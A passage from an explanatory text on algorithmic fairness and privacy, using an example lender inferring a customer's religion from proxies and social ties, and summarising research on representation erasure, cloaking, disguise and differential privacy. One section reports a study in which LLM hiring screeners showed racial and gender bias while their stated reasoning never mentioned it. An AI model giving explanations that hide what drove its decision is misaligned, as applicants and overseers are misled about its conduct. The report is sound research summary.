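Feldman and colleagues propose a gentler method, which changes the values in each column so that every group has the same distribution. In an invented example, women's average test score is 550 and men's is 400. A woman and a man who are each average for their group would both get a repaired score of 475. People keep their rank within their own group, but the score alone no longer reveals which group they belong to.

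The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the balanced error rate. For predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year, a full repair for gender reduced it from about 74% to 72%. For predicting good and bad credit risks in a German dataset, a full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. They suspect that the difference comes from the data. They also point out that accuracy may be the wrong goal if past discrimination affected the outcomes the model learns to predict.

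The method has limits that matter for relational proxies. Because it repairs each column separately, it would leave the pattern of Friday shopping and candles untouched. It also works only on values with a natural order, so the researchers dropped unordered categories before they started. The names of Ben's friends and the groups he belongs to have no such order. To carry out the repair, the lender also needs to know people's religion, the information it had tried to delete.

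Deleting the trait can even make unequal results worse. Gillis and Spiess give the example of a credit score that treats loans from finance companies less favourably than loans from banks. If minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, the score may underrate their creditworthiness. A model with data on minority status can learn to give the score less weight for these borrowers, but without that data it may have to treat the same score alike for everyone.

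People react to missing information too. Some US laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes research by Agan and Starr (2018) on the effects of these laws. Applicants with a record got more callbacks, but employers who could no longer see the records tended to judge Black applicants as a group, which disadvantaged Black applicants without a record.

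## Can the trait be removed from a model's internal representation?

Deleting columns doesn't hide applicants' religion, so the lender could change its model instead. Many models first turn an applicant's data into a representation, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and then calculate the credit score from that list. If the list contained no information about religion, no score calculated from it alone could track religion.

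### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training aims for this by using three networks. An encoder turns each applicant's data into a representation, and a classifier uses the representation to predict default. The adversary uses the same representation to predict the sensitive trait A. Training repeats these steps many times:

1. The encoder produces representations for a batch of applicants.
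2. The classifier predicts who will default, and the adversary predicts who belongs to the religion.
3. The program adjusts the adversary so that it makes fewer mistakes about religion.
4. The program adjusts the encoder and classifier so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes about default. It also adjusts the encoder so that the adversary makes *more* mistakes about religion.

The encoder's training therefore minimizes

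(classifier's loss) − λ × (adversary's loss),

where a loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and λ sets the penalty on the encoder when the adversary succeeds. If this works, the adversary ends up doing no better than a coin toss.

A trait can remain in a model's internal representation even when the adversary used to remove it can only guess. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell positive tweets from negative ones and tried to remove the tweet author's race, which they took from estimates based on wording and location. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0%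 accuracy, and with 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

The same thing happened with other tasks and traits:

| Task | Trait | Trait recovered, no adversary | Trait recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
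| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Whenever the adversary learns to use a clue, training changes the encoder, and the information may survive in another form. The fresh predictor has an easier task because the encoder no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. These helped somewhat, but none removed the traits completely.

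### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure has the more modest goal of protecting only against linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. Its protection against these predictors is mathematically proven.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove gender from word representations. They trained a linear predictor to tell 7,500 words with male associations from 7,500 with female ones. They then removed the direction that the predictor used from all the representations, so that predictor no longer worked. Other directions still contained information about gender, so they repeated the process with a new predictor each time, for 35 rounds in all. The accuracy of linear predictors fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

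All that repetition turned out to be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the average representation of each group, gives similar protection and disturbs the rest of the representation less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved that linear predictors fail exactly when the two groups have the same average representation:

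E[x | A = 1] = E[x | A = 0].

Half of this follows from the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score on the group's average representation. If members and non-members have the same average representation, every linear predictor gives them the same average score, and none beats giving everyone the same prediction. The method, also called LEACE, makes the two averages equal while changing the data as little as possible. It rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the averages, and then undoes the rescaling.

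Suppose we have two numbers for each of four customers. The first is 1 if the customer shops at a particular grocer. The second is how far their spending in one month of the year differs from usual, in hundreds of dollars. In that month, some members of the religion fast and others give feasts.

| Customer | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Member who gives feasts | (1, 3) | (0.5, 3) |
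| Member who fasts | (1, −3) | (0.5, −3) |
| Non-member | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Non-member | (0, −1) | (0.5, −1) |

Before erasure, the first number identifies the members perfectly. LEACE sets it to 0.5 for everyone, so both groups now average (0.5, 0). Logistic regression on the new numbers would give all four customers a 50% chance of being a member. But squaring the second number gives 9 for both members and 1 for both non-members, so a predictor that can compute squares can still tell members from non-members perfectly.

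The linear guarantee covers only predictors judged by a smooth loss like the one logistic regression uses, not by the number of correct answers, so a linear rule can still get most answers right. For example, flagging everyone whose second number is above 2 is a linear rule, and it gets three of the four customers right.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on predicting people's professions from short biographies, as represented by BERT, an early language model from Google. Among people who had a given profession, the classifier identified it correctly more often for one gender than the other, with a typical gap of 19.8 percentage points. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 8.4 points and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 15.8 points. Refitting, which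 a company would naturally do after changing its data, therefore undid about two thirds of the improvement.

Non-linear predictors can also recover erased traits from the representations of image models. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase visible attributes, such as high cheekbones, from four models' representations of celebrity photos. On the photos used to fit the erasure, a linear predictor had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the proof guarantees. On new photos, linear predictors reached 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

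Some methods target non-linear predictors. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, repeats the projection with a neural network in place of a linear predictor. But Belrose and colleagues note that erasure designed for one family of non-linear predictors has failed to stop others. They conjecture that stopping all of them without destroying the data is intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

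### Why a network can put the trait back

The lender's contact lists also make religion harder to remove, because graph neural networks mix each person's representation with those of their contacts. This mixing can strengthen a trace of religion that was too faint to matter in any one person's data.

Suppose the lender has removed nearly all signs of religion from each customer's own data. One remaining number averages 0.1 for members and −0.1 for non-members, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. By the bell-curve formula used for Facebook likes, it predicts religion with an AUC of only 0.56. If the model averages this number over each customer's 100 contacts, 80 of whom share the customer's religion, the group averages move closer together, to 0.06 and −0.06. But averaging 100 independent values shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.1, so the groups are 1.2 standard deviations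 apart instead of 0.2, and the AUC rises to about 0.80.

The links can also reveal the trait, even if no trace of it remains in anyone's own data. In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2020) measured the effect of using links in models that predicted the field of work of users on Pokec, a Slovak social network. Home region stood in for a sensitive trait. In one sample of 67,797 people, about 95% of the links joined people from the same region.

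| What the model used | Accuracy | Difference between regions in how often it made a given prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's profile | 65.3% | 3.8 points |
| Profile and position in the network | 68.6% | 6.9 points |
| Graph neural network | 70.2% | 9.9 points |

Using the links made the predictions more accurate but less equal. The same happened in a second Pokec sample. In a sample of 403 basketball players, the increase in inequality was smaller and less certain.

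Dai and Wang's remedy, FairGNN, adds an adversary to the graph neural network and penalizes predictions that vary with the trait. They assumed that only 200 of the users had disclosed their region, too few to train an adversary well, so FairGNN first estimates the region of everyone else. They report that FairGNN makes predictions much fairer while keeping accuracy high. But a lender that used it to stop a model from inferring religion would first have to guess every customer's religion. That would break a ban on inferring the trait, even if it helped the lender comply with a ban on acting on the trait or on unequal results.

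Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagined a button that says "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They trained a separate filter for each trait against an adversary trained to predict that trait, so that each user could choose which traits to remove. Unlike many researchers, they then trained new predictors to test whether the traits could still be recovered from the filtered embeddings.

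On the MovieLens data, the model learned from users' film ratings and was not given their age, gender or occupation. A newly trained predictor could still infer gender from the model's representations with an AUC of 0.71. With filters trained jointly to remove gender, age and occupation, this fell to 0.51. The typical error in predicted ratings rose by about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, which is a fairly large loss of accuracy. On Reddit, the filters had to hide whether a user had commented in a particular community, which is itself a relational proxy. They nearly succeeded, but predictions of which communities people used became roughly 10% worse.

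Results were much weaker on Freebase, a database of facts in which labels such as "award nominee" stood in for sensitive traits. Newly trained predictors still had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81, down from 0.97 to 0.99. The average rank the model gave the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton suggest this happened because the labels were very relevant to the model's task. A lender would probably have the same problem if its customers' religion were closely related to repayment.

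### What complete removal costs

If the lender managed to remove religion completely, the representations would follow the same distribution for members and non-members, and any decision based only on them would have the same approval rate in both groups. A complete ban on implicit inference would therefore also ban unequal results.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out the least that this can cost. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay, and let Err₀ and Err₁ be the shares of wrong predictions among non-members and members. Under demographic parity,

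Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ | P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1) |.

A lender might have 100 non-member applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 member applicants, of whom 40 would. Parity requires it to predict repayment for the same number of people in each group. If it predicts that 50 in each group will repay, it must be wrong about at least 10 people in each. If it predicts 60, it could be right about every non-member, but it must be wrong about at least 20 members. Whatever number it picks, and however the trait is removed, the two error rates add up to at least 0.2, the difference between the repayment rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

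If parity holds only approximately, the minimum is the difference in base rates minus the remaining difference in approval rates. For a lender that tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates, the minimum would be 0.15.

Under this bound, parity need not make an existing model worse, because the model's error rates may already add up to more than the minimum. In their own experiment, for example, Zhao and Gordon predicted which adults in US census data earned at least $50,000 a year, using an adversary to remove gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so exact parity requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 19.7 percentage points.

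| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in predictions of high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The ordinary model was already well above the minimum. Increasing the weight to 5 removed most of the gap and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. Increasing it to 50 raised the error by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further.

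Overall accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If members make up 5% of applicants, the lender could be wrong about 20% of members and nobody else and still meet the bound, because its overall error would be only 1%.

The bound also measures error against the recorded outcomes, so a higher error rate may not mean the predictions are worse if past discrimination affected those outcomes.

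### Editing a model that screens job applicants

Most companies that use a large language model didn't train it, so they usually first try to make it fair by giving it an instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on models that decided which job applicants to interview. They gave each model the same résumé under names that suggested a Black or a White applicant, or a man or a woman. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias. One warning also asked the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

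With a minimal job description, the warnings seemed to work, and interview rates were nearly equal. The researchers then added realistic details such as the employer's name, the location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black applicants by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points. Across the experiments, differences reached 12 points, and every clear bias favoured Black applicants over White applicants or women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

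The models' explanations did not reveal this. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In another test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). This is a relational proxy for race that an employer can't easily delete, because education is a legitimate part of a résumé.

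Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models from the inside:

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people and averaged its internal representations for each group, at every layer.
2. They took the difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, as the direction u that stands for race.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
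4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved every representation v to the midpoint, using v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

They did the same for gender. After the edit, every applicant sits halfway between the groups along these directions. The table shows the results for the college test, averaged over the four warnings:

| Model | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 points for the Black colleges | 1.0 for the White colleges |
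| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 for the Black colleges | 2.1 for the White colleges |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 for the Black colleges | 1.0 for the Black colleges |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 for the Black colleges | 0.3 for the Black colleges |

This result is impressive because the invented scenarios had nothing to do with these colleges. It also suggests that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige. But the results varied around the averages, and with one of the warnings, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured the White colleges by 4.5 points.

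The edit had side effects too. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma also selected more applicants of both races for interviews. In the test that used Meta's details and put names on the résumés, the share selected rose from about 48% to 67% for White applicants and from about 59% to 67% for Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting the bias alone wouldn't raise the rate for both groups.

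Karvonen and Marks aimed to change a model's decisions and didn't claim to erase every trace of race. Their results are evidence that editing a model can help a company obey a ban on acting on a trait, but they don't show that the edited model can no longer infer the trait.

Later studies suggest that employers can't assume which group a model will favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that racial bias had reversed between model generations. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés set in Singapore, in which languages indicated ethnicity and hobbies indicated gender. Résumés that suggested Chinese or White men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, and asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably help. Moving everyone to a midpoint has the advantage that a company doesn't need to know which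 group the model favours, but it would still have to find the direction again for each new model and check the results.

### What a claim of removal has to specify

A claim that religion has been removed from a model is too vague to check unless the developer states which predictors failed to recover it, how many labelled examples they were trained on, and whether the auditor trained them after the removal was finished.

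A claim that a trait has been removed also has to specify which people the test covered. Ravfogel et al. warned that a method could hide gender across a whole dataset while leaving it recoverable within a group such as nurses. He et al. found this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The hospital might want to share representations of the X-rays that let others detect collapsed lungs without revealing who has had a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. Most patients with a tube also have a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.89.

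After LEACE, the best predictor of the tube had an AUC of only 0.80. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC was still 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure, so the representations revealed more than the diagnosis did. An auditor who only compared the 0.80 with the AUC from the diagnosis alone could miss this. Another removal method made it easier for neural networks to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis than with no removal at all.

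He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods when the trait and the task are related. If linear predictors can still predict repayment but can't recover religion among all the lender's customers, they can recover some information about religion among those who repaid, those who defaulted or both. For the hospital, erasing the trait separately within each diagnosis left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did, but a linear predictor for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.73.

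Finally, the claim has to specify what data the lender may add later. Friday shopping and candle purchases revealed the customers' religion only in combination. If the lender's representations contain only the candle purchases, no predictor can infer religion from them. The lender could pass that test honestly, then make religion predictable again a year later by adding the day of the week to its payment records.

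## Can people hide their traits, and does differential privacy help?

Removing religion from a model requires a willing lender. Ben could instead change what the lender sees by hiding some of his likes, adding misleading ones or concealing his social ties.

### Hiding likes

*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2016) proposed a "cloaking device" that lets people hide chosen likes from a predictive model. The device looks for the fewest likes a person would have to hide to stop the model from making a given inference.

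In a linear model, working out how many likes to hide is easy because each like adds a fixed amount to the score. Suppose Ben's five likes add 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to his score for a religion, for a total of 3.0, and an advertiser targets everyone above 1.5. Hiding the like that counts most lowers his score to 1.8, and hiding the next one lowers it to 1.0, so Ben has to hide two likes to avoid being targeted.

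Chen and colleagues tried this on 164,883 American Facebook users, with the same kind of model that Kosinski and colleagues had used. For each of 23 traits, they assumed that an advertiser targets the 10% of users with the highest scores. On average, these users had to hide 7.5 likes, or about 2% to 3% of their total. People who really had the trait usually had to hide more than people the model had flagged by mistake:

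| Inference | Likes to hide if it is true | Likes to hide if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| Lesbian woman | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Muslim | 27.8 | 2.9 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 23 traits | 9.9 | 5.6 |

These numbers make hiding look easier than it is, because "hidden" only means that a person has dropped out of the top 10%. Ben's score of 1.0 may still be well above average, and a lender that uses the score rather than a cut-off would learn something from it.

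A company can also make cloaking harder by changing its model. When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, the average number of likes a user had to hide rose from 7.5 to about 50, while the predictions became only slightly less accurate. Naive Bayes treats every like as independent evidence, as the calculation for Ben's ten contacts did. If several likes tend to go together, it counts nearly the same evidence several times, and the user has to hide most of those likes.

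Cloaking can also wear off as people like new things. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, removed a random half of each person's likes, cloaked everyone the model placed in the top 5%, and then gradually put the missing likes back as if they were new. Among people who had cloaked the inference "male", 57.6% were still hidden after the first 10% of these likes had been put back, and 21.5% after all of them had.

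Hiding whole topics worked for longer. Goethals and colleagues sorted the pages into 50 topics, each made up of pages that tended to attract the same people. If a user had to hide one page, the system also hid every other page in its topic, including any the user liked later. This kept 86.6% of the "male" group hidden after all the likes had returned. One user, called John in the paper, could stop the model from labelling him a Republican by hiding "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", but the label came back as he liked more pages. Hiding the two topics those pages belonged to, which were mostly about right-wing politics and Christianity, kept the label away and left 149 of his 175 likes visible.

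The tradeoff was less personalization. Predictions of personality, which a platform might use to choose content people enjoy, became less accurate, though usually only a little. The study simulated the passage of time, so it can't show what happens when people's tastes change.

Cloaking also needs the platform's help. To tell Ben which of his likes to hide, the platform has to run a model that infers his religion, and a strict ban on inferring sensitive traits would forbid that.

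### Adding misleading likes

Ben could also keep his real likes and add false ones. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) did this with film ratings. It added ratings of films associated with women to men's profiles, and ratings of films associated with men to women's profiles. Adding 10% more ratings reduced the accuracy of a model that infers gender from 80.2% to 2.5%.

A good disguise should reduce a model's accuracy to that of guessing, but no lower. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) point out in *BlurM(or)e* that when a model is wrong 97.5% of the time, anyone who knows about BlurMe can reverse every answer and be right 97.5% of the time. BlurMe would then have made gender easier to infer, because its false ratings depend on the user's real gender.

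The program is also easy to notice, because it adds ratings for the same few films to many people's profiles. One film, for example, ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings. Strucks and colleagues' version stops adding a film once its ratings have doubled, and it removes some ratings from very active users. With 10% extra ratings, this version reduced accuracy from 76% to 19%. But someone who knew about it could also reverse the answers and be right 81% of the time, more than the original 76%.

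A small change to the model, which users can't control, can make such a program much less effective. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, BlurMe reduced the model's accuracy only from 81% to 70%.

Chance can stop the disguise from pointing back to the truth. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) uses random draws to decide which of the most gender-typical items to change. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, built randomness into the choice of disguise. They tried to hide which of 25 cities a person had lived in from the person's ratings of phone apps. Their method has two steps:

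1. For each city, find the smallest change to the ratings that makes the defender's own model guess that city.
2. Pick a city at random and make the corresponding change. The probabilities should be as close as possible to a target, such as each city's share of the population, without exceeding a limit on the average number of changed ratings.

Suppose there are only two cities, each with a target of 50%. Ben's ratings already point to his real city, so no changes are needed for him to appear to live there, but six are needed for the other city. If Ben allows three changes on average, the program can pick each city half the time, and the model is right half the time. If he allows only 1.5 on average, the program can pick the false city a quarter of the time, and the model is right 75% of the time.

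In the experiment, a neural network identified the right city for 39% of people, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. Changing about four ratings per person lowered its accuracy to roughly 10%. The defender doesn't need to know the person's real city or have a copy of the attacker's model. When the two sides trained their models on entirely different people, accuracy stayed below 15%.

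Jia and Gong also tested attackers who adapt. Training the attacker's model on disguised profiles hardly helped. The attack that best resisted the disguise first tried to clean the data by keeping only patterns that many users' ratings share. But cleaning also removes real information, so this attack was right only 27% of the time even without a disguise. Its accuracy also fell towards 10% as the number of changes grew. They tried only this one way of removing the false ratings, so a better one might make the disguise less effective. An attacker can also study Ben's disguise for as long as it likes, because he has to choose it first.

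Rating an app he has never used costs Ben almost nothing. Misleading a lender that reads his bank statements would mean actually buying things.

### Hiding and changing ties

A friends list is harder to hide than a like, because each friendship appears on two lists. Dey, Tang and colleagues collected the public profiles of 1.47 million Facebook users in New York in 2010 for *Estimating Age Privacy Leakage in Online Social Networks*. About 17% of the users hid their friends lists. Dey and colleagues searched everyone else's lists for the names of the users who hid theirs, and found at least 15 friends for 46% of them.

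Dey and colleagues then estimated people's ages, partly from the ages of their friends. For users who hid their age, school graduation year and friends list, the average error was 2.81 years, hardly worse than the 2.71 years for users overall. Guessing the same age for everyone gave an error of more than eight years. As a simple fix, they suggested that when someone hides their friends list, Facebook should also remove them from their friends' public lists. In *Social Spy* (2014), a later test on Facebook, Burattin, Cascavilla and Conti recovered about 25% of people's hidden friends on average, and more than 70% for some users.

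Even if both friends hide a tie, the rest of the network may reveal it. If Ben and Clara have a dozen friends in common, they probably know each other. In *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in networks after hiding 10% of the links. Among users of the music service LastFM, the shortest remaining path between two people with a hidden link averaged 2.5 steps, compared with 5.6 for two people with no link.

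Wu and colleagues propose publishing an altered network. Their program trains a simulated attacker to find hidden links, then adds and removes other links so that the attacker fails, while keeping the network as close as possible to the original. It repeats this hundreds of times. On a network of citations between scientific papers, it reduced one attacker's AUC for the hidden links to about 0.5. A model trained on the altered network could still predict other missing links with an AUC of about 0.81.

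The researchers chose the hidden links at random, but people don't choose that way and might hide exactly those friends who share a stigmatized trait. The method protects links rather than traits, so the published network could still reveal Ben's religion through the ties he never tried to hide. The company that alters the network also keeps the original.

Ben could go further and change whom he knows. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models borrowers who know that lenders score their networks. Those who want a better score may form fewer ties and choose people more like themselves, which can make the scores more or less accurate. Scores become more accurate when creditworthy people drop riskier friends, because everyone's remaining ties then reveal more about them. The network may also break into separate groups, leaving poorer borrowers more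 isolated. The model is theoretical and not evidence of what borrowers do, but no privacy setting would prevent the harm it describes.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy puts the burden on whoever analyses the data. It limits how much any one person's record can change the result. A randomized computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

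P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose an observer knows every record except Ben's and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben's is in the data. The published result can raise that estimate only so far:

| ε | e^ε | Highest estimate after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10.

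Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer to explain what differential privacy doesn't cover. A smoker's insurer reads the study and raises his premium. The study has harmed him and changed what the insurer believes about his health, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy limits the risk of taking part in a study while leaving researchers free to learn facts about the population, which is usually the reason for doing the study.

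Inferring a trait from ties works like the smoking study. Suppose 100,000 people tell a researcher their own religion and that of one randomly chosen contact. Of the 10,000 members of Ben's suspected religion, 3,000 name another member. Publishing that count with ε = 0.1 typically changes it by about 10, so the share stays very close to 30%. The lender can put the published shares into the earlier calculation and still conclude that Ben has an 82% chance of being a member, even if he wasn't in the study.

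A stronger version, local differential privacy, would protect Ben better. His phone would add noise to his record before sending it, so that any two possible records would be nearly equally likely to produce a given noisy record. With ε = 1 for the whole record, nothing the phone sends could multiply the odds that he is a member by more than 2.72. The lender's estimate could rise from a base rate of 10% to at most 23%.

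Unlike AttriGuard's protection, this guarantee holds against every possible model. But it puts the same limit on everything else the lender might learn from the record, including whether Ben will repay. Jia and Gong found that a local method had to add much more noise than AttriGuard to reduce an attacker's accuracy by the same amount, because it has to hide all differences between people, not just those related to the trait. The local method also doesn't protect Ben from evidence that his friends send.

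Applying differential privacy to a whole network has similar limits. *Taipan* tested its attack on artificial networks that a differentially private program had generated from real ones. The privacy guarantee covered each person and all their ties. In one sample from the social network Pokec, the attack's average accuracy was about 74% whether ε was 0.1 or 10. The program worked mainly by removing links, and the remaining links still tended to join similar people. It also didn't specifically remove clues from people's own profiles, so the test doesn't show how much the ties alone revealed. The noise did reduce the leakage on a much smaller credit dataset.

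### When people's records depend on each other

Ties cause a further problem. The guarantee covers a change in one record, but other people's records may contain the same information.

Suppose Ben lives with nine relatives, and an infection spreads so easily that either all ten of them have it or none does. A health agency publishes the number of cases at their address with ε = 1, adding noise with an average size of 1. A published figure of 10.3 is about 22,000 times as likely if the whole family is infected as if nobody is. In effect, Ben has the protection of ε = 10. Withdrawing his own record wouldn't have helped, because the other nine records would still have indicated whether he was infected.

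Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) proved in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* that, without assumptions about how the data arose, it's impossible to publish a useful result and also guarantee that it reveals nothing about a particular person. This is because a useful result has to help people tell some possible datasets apart, such as a town with 2,000 members of a religion and a town with 8,000. If an observer happens to know that Ben belongs to the larger religion in town, the town's total reveals Ben's religion.

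Real observers rarely have knowledge that convenient, so a weaker promise can still be worth having. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study a promise about the inference itself. Inferential privacy limits how much a result can change the odds of one value of a person's data against another:

(odds after seeing the result) / (odds before) ≤ e^ν.

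If people's records are independent, an ε-differentially private computation achieves ν = ε. In Ben's household, where the records are perfectly correlated, ν can reach 10ε. Ghosh and Kleinberg derive limits for cases in between, provided people influence each other weakly enough.

This protection requires either more noise or a stronger assumption. To get ν = 1 for Ben's household, the agency has to set ε to 0.1, which raises the average noise from 1 to 10. That would hardly matter in a count for a whole city, but it makes a count for one address useless. Homophily can link Ben's religion to that of hundreds of people, and protecting him against all of those links could take enough noise to hide the pattern the researcher wanted to study. If the agency assumes the links are weaker than they are, it can add less noise, but the guarantee no longer holds.

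### Has the model leaked, or has someone made a good guess?

Suppose a lender trains a model on customers who stated their religion, and an outsider later uses the model to guess one customer's religion correctly. The model may have leaked something it learned from her record. Or the outsider may have guessed it from her other data, as anyone could if they knew what members of that religion tend to buy. Statisticians use the term imputation for filling in missing values this way.

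In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans measured how much a trained model helps an attacker infer a trait. They compared attackers who could use the model with attackers who couldn't but knew just as much about the population. If the first group identifies a trait correctly 82% of the time and the second 80%, the model has added only two percentage points. Earlier attacks that had looked alarming revealed no more than imputation, which means guessing the trait without the model.

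Jayaraman and Evans did find a leak when the attacker could look inside the model. Their attack finds the artificial neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive trait, then flags a record if those neurons respond strongly enough. It reliably identified some people whom imputation would have missed. Training the model with differential privacy didn't prevent this. That would make sense if the neurons reflected a pattern in the population, which differential privacy isn't meant to hide.

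Averages can hide a leak that affects only some people. Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, showed that an attack can do badly on the data as a whole and still work well on particular groups. An attacker can find those groups by comparing the model's confidence in its answers, then target them. An auditor should therefore compare the model with imputation separately for each group.

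Imputation also works better on some people than on others. In *Taipan*'s tests, the attack worked better on people with many ties and on people whose contacts shared their traits. The religion of someone in a close religious community may be easy to infer even if no model has ever been given her record.

The two problems need different defences. A lender worried about leaks from its training records can train with differential privacy and stop outsiders from seeing the model's internal workings or exact confidence scores. Neither measure protects Ben if the lender applies an ordinary statistical pattern to his contacts. Protecting him would require either giving the lender less information about him, for example through local noise or a ban on reading contact lists, or limiting how it may use the information it has.

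## Can a system be allowed to know a trait but not to act on it?

Hiding Ben's religion from the lender takes effort, discards information and often fails. The alternative is to let the lender know the religion of some or all of its customers and control how its system uses that information. This approach drops the ban on inferring religion, and usually the ban on collecting it, in order to enforce a ban on acting on it or on unequal results.

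### Training with the trait, predicting without it

When the lender deleted religion from its data, proxies took over part of religion's weight. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method to eliminate such proxy effects. For the lender, it works like this:

1. Fit the model to past borrowers with every variable, including religion, so that no proxy has to stand in for it.
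2. Keep the resulting weights.
3. When scoring new applicants, enter the same value for everyone's religion, namely the population average.

To see what this changes, add debt to the earlier example. Let D be the share of income that goes on debt payments, which averages 0.4 for members and 0.3 for non-members. As before, S is the share of contacts who are members, which averages 0.6 for members and 0.1 for non-members. The true relationship is

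Y = 70 − 10A + 0 × S − 20D + e.

Suppose a regression of religion on both variables has slopes of 0.8 for S and 0.5 for D. Deleting religion then gives S a weight of −8 and changes the weight of D from −20 to −25, because debt becomes a proxy for religion too. If 10% of the population are members, the new method instead predicts

70 − 10 × 0.1 + 0 × S − 20D = 69 − 20D.

| Model | Weight on contacts | Weight on debt | Average gap between the groups |
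|---|---|---|---|
| Uses religion | 0 | −20 | 12 points |
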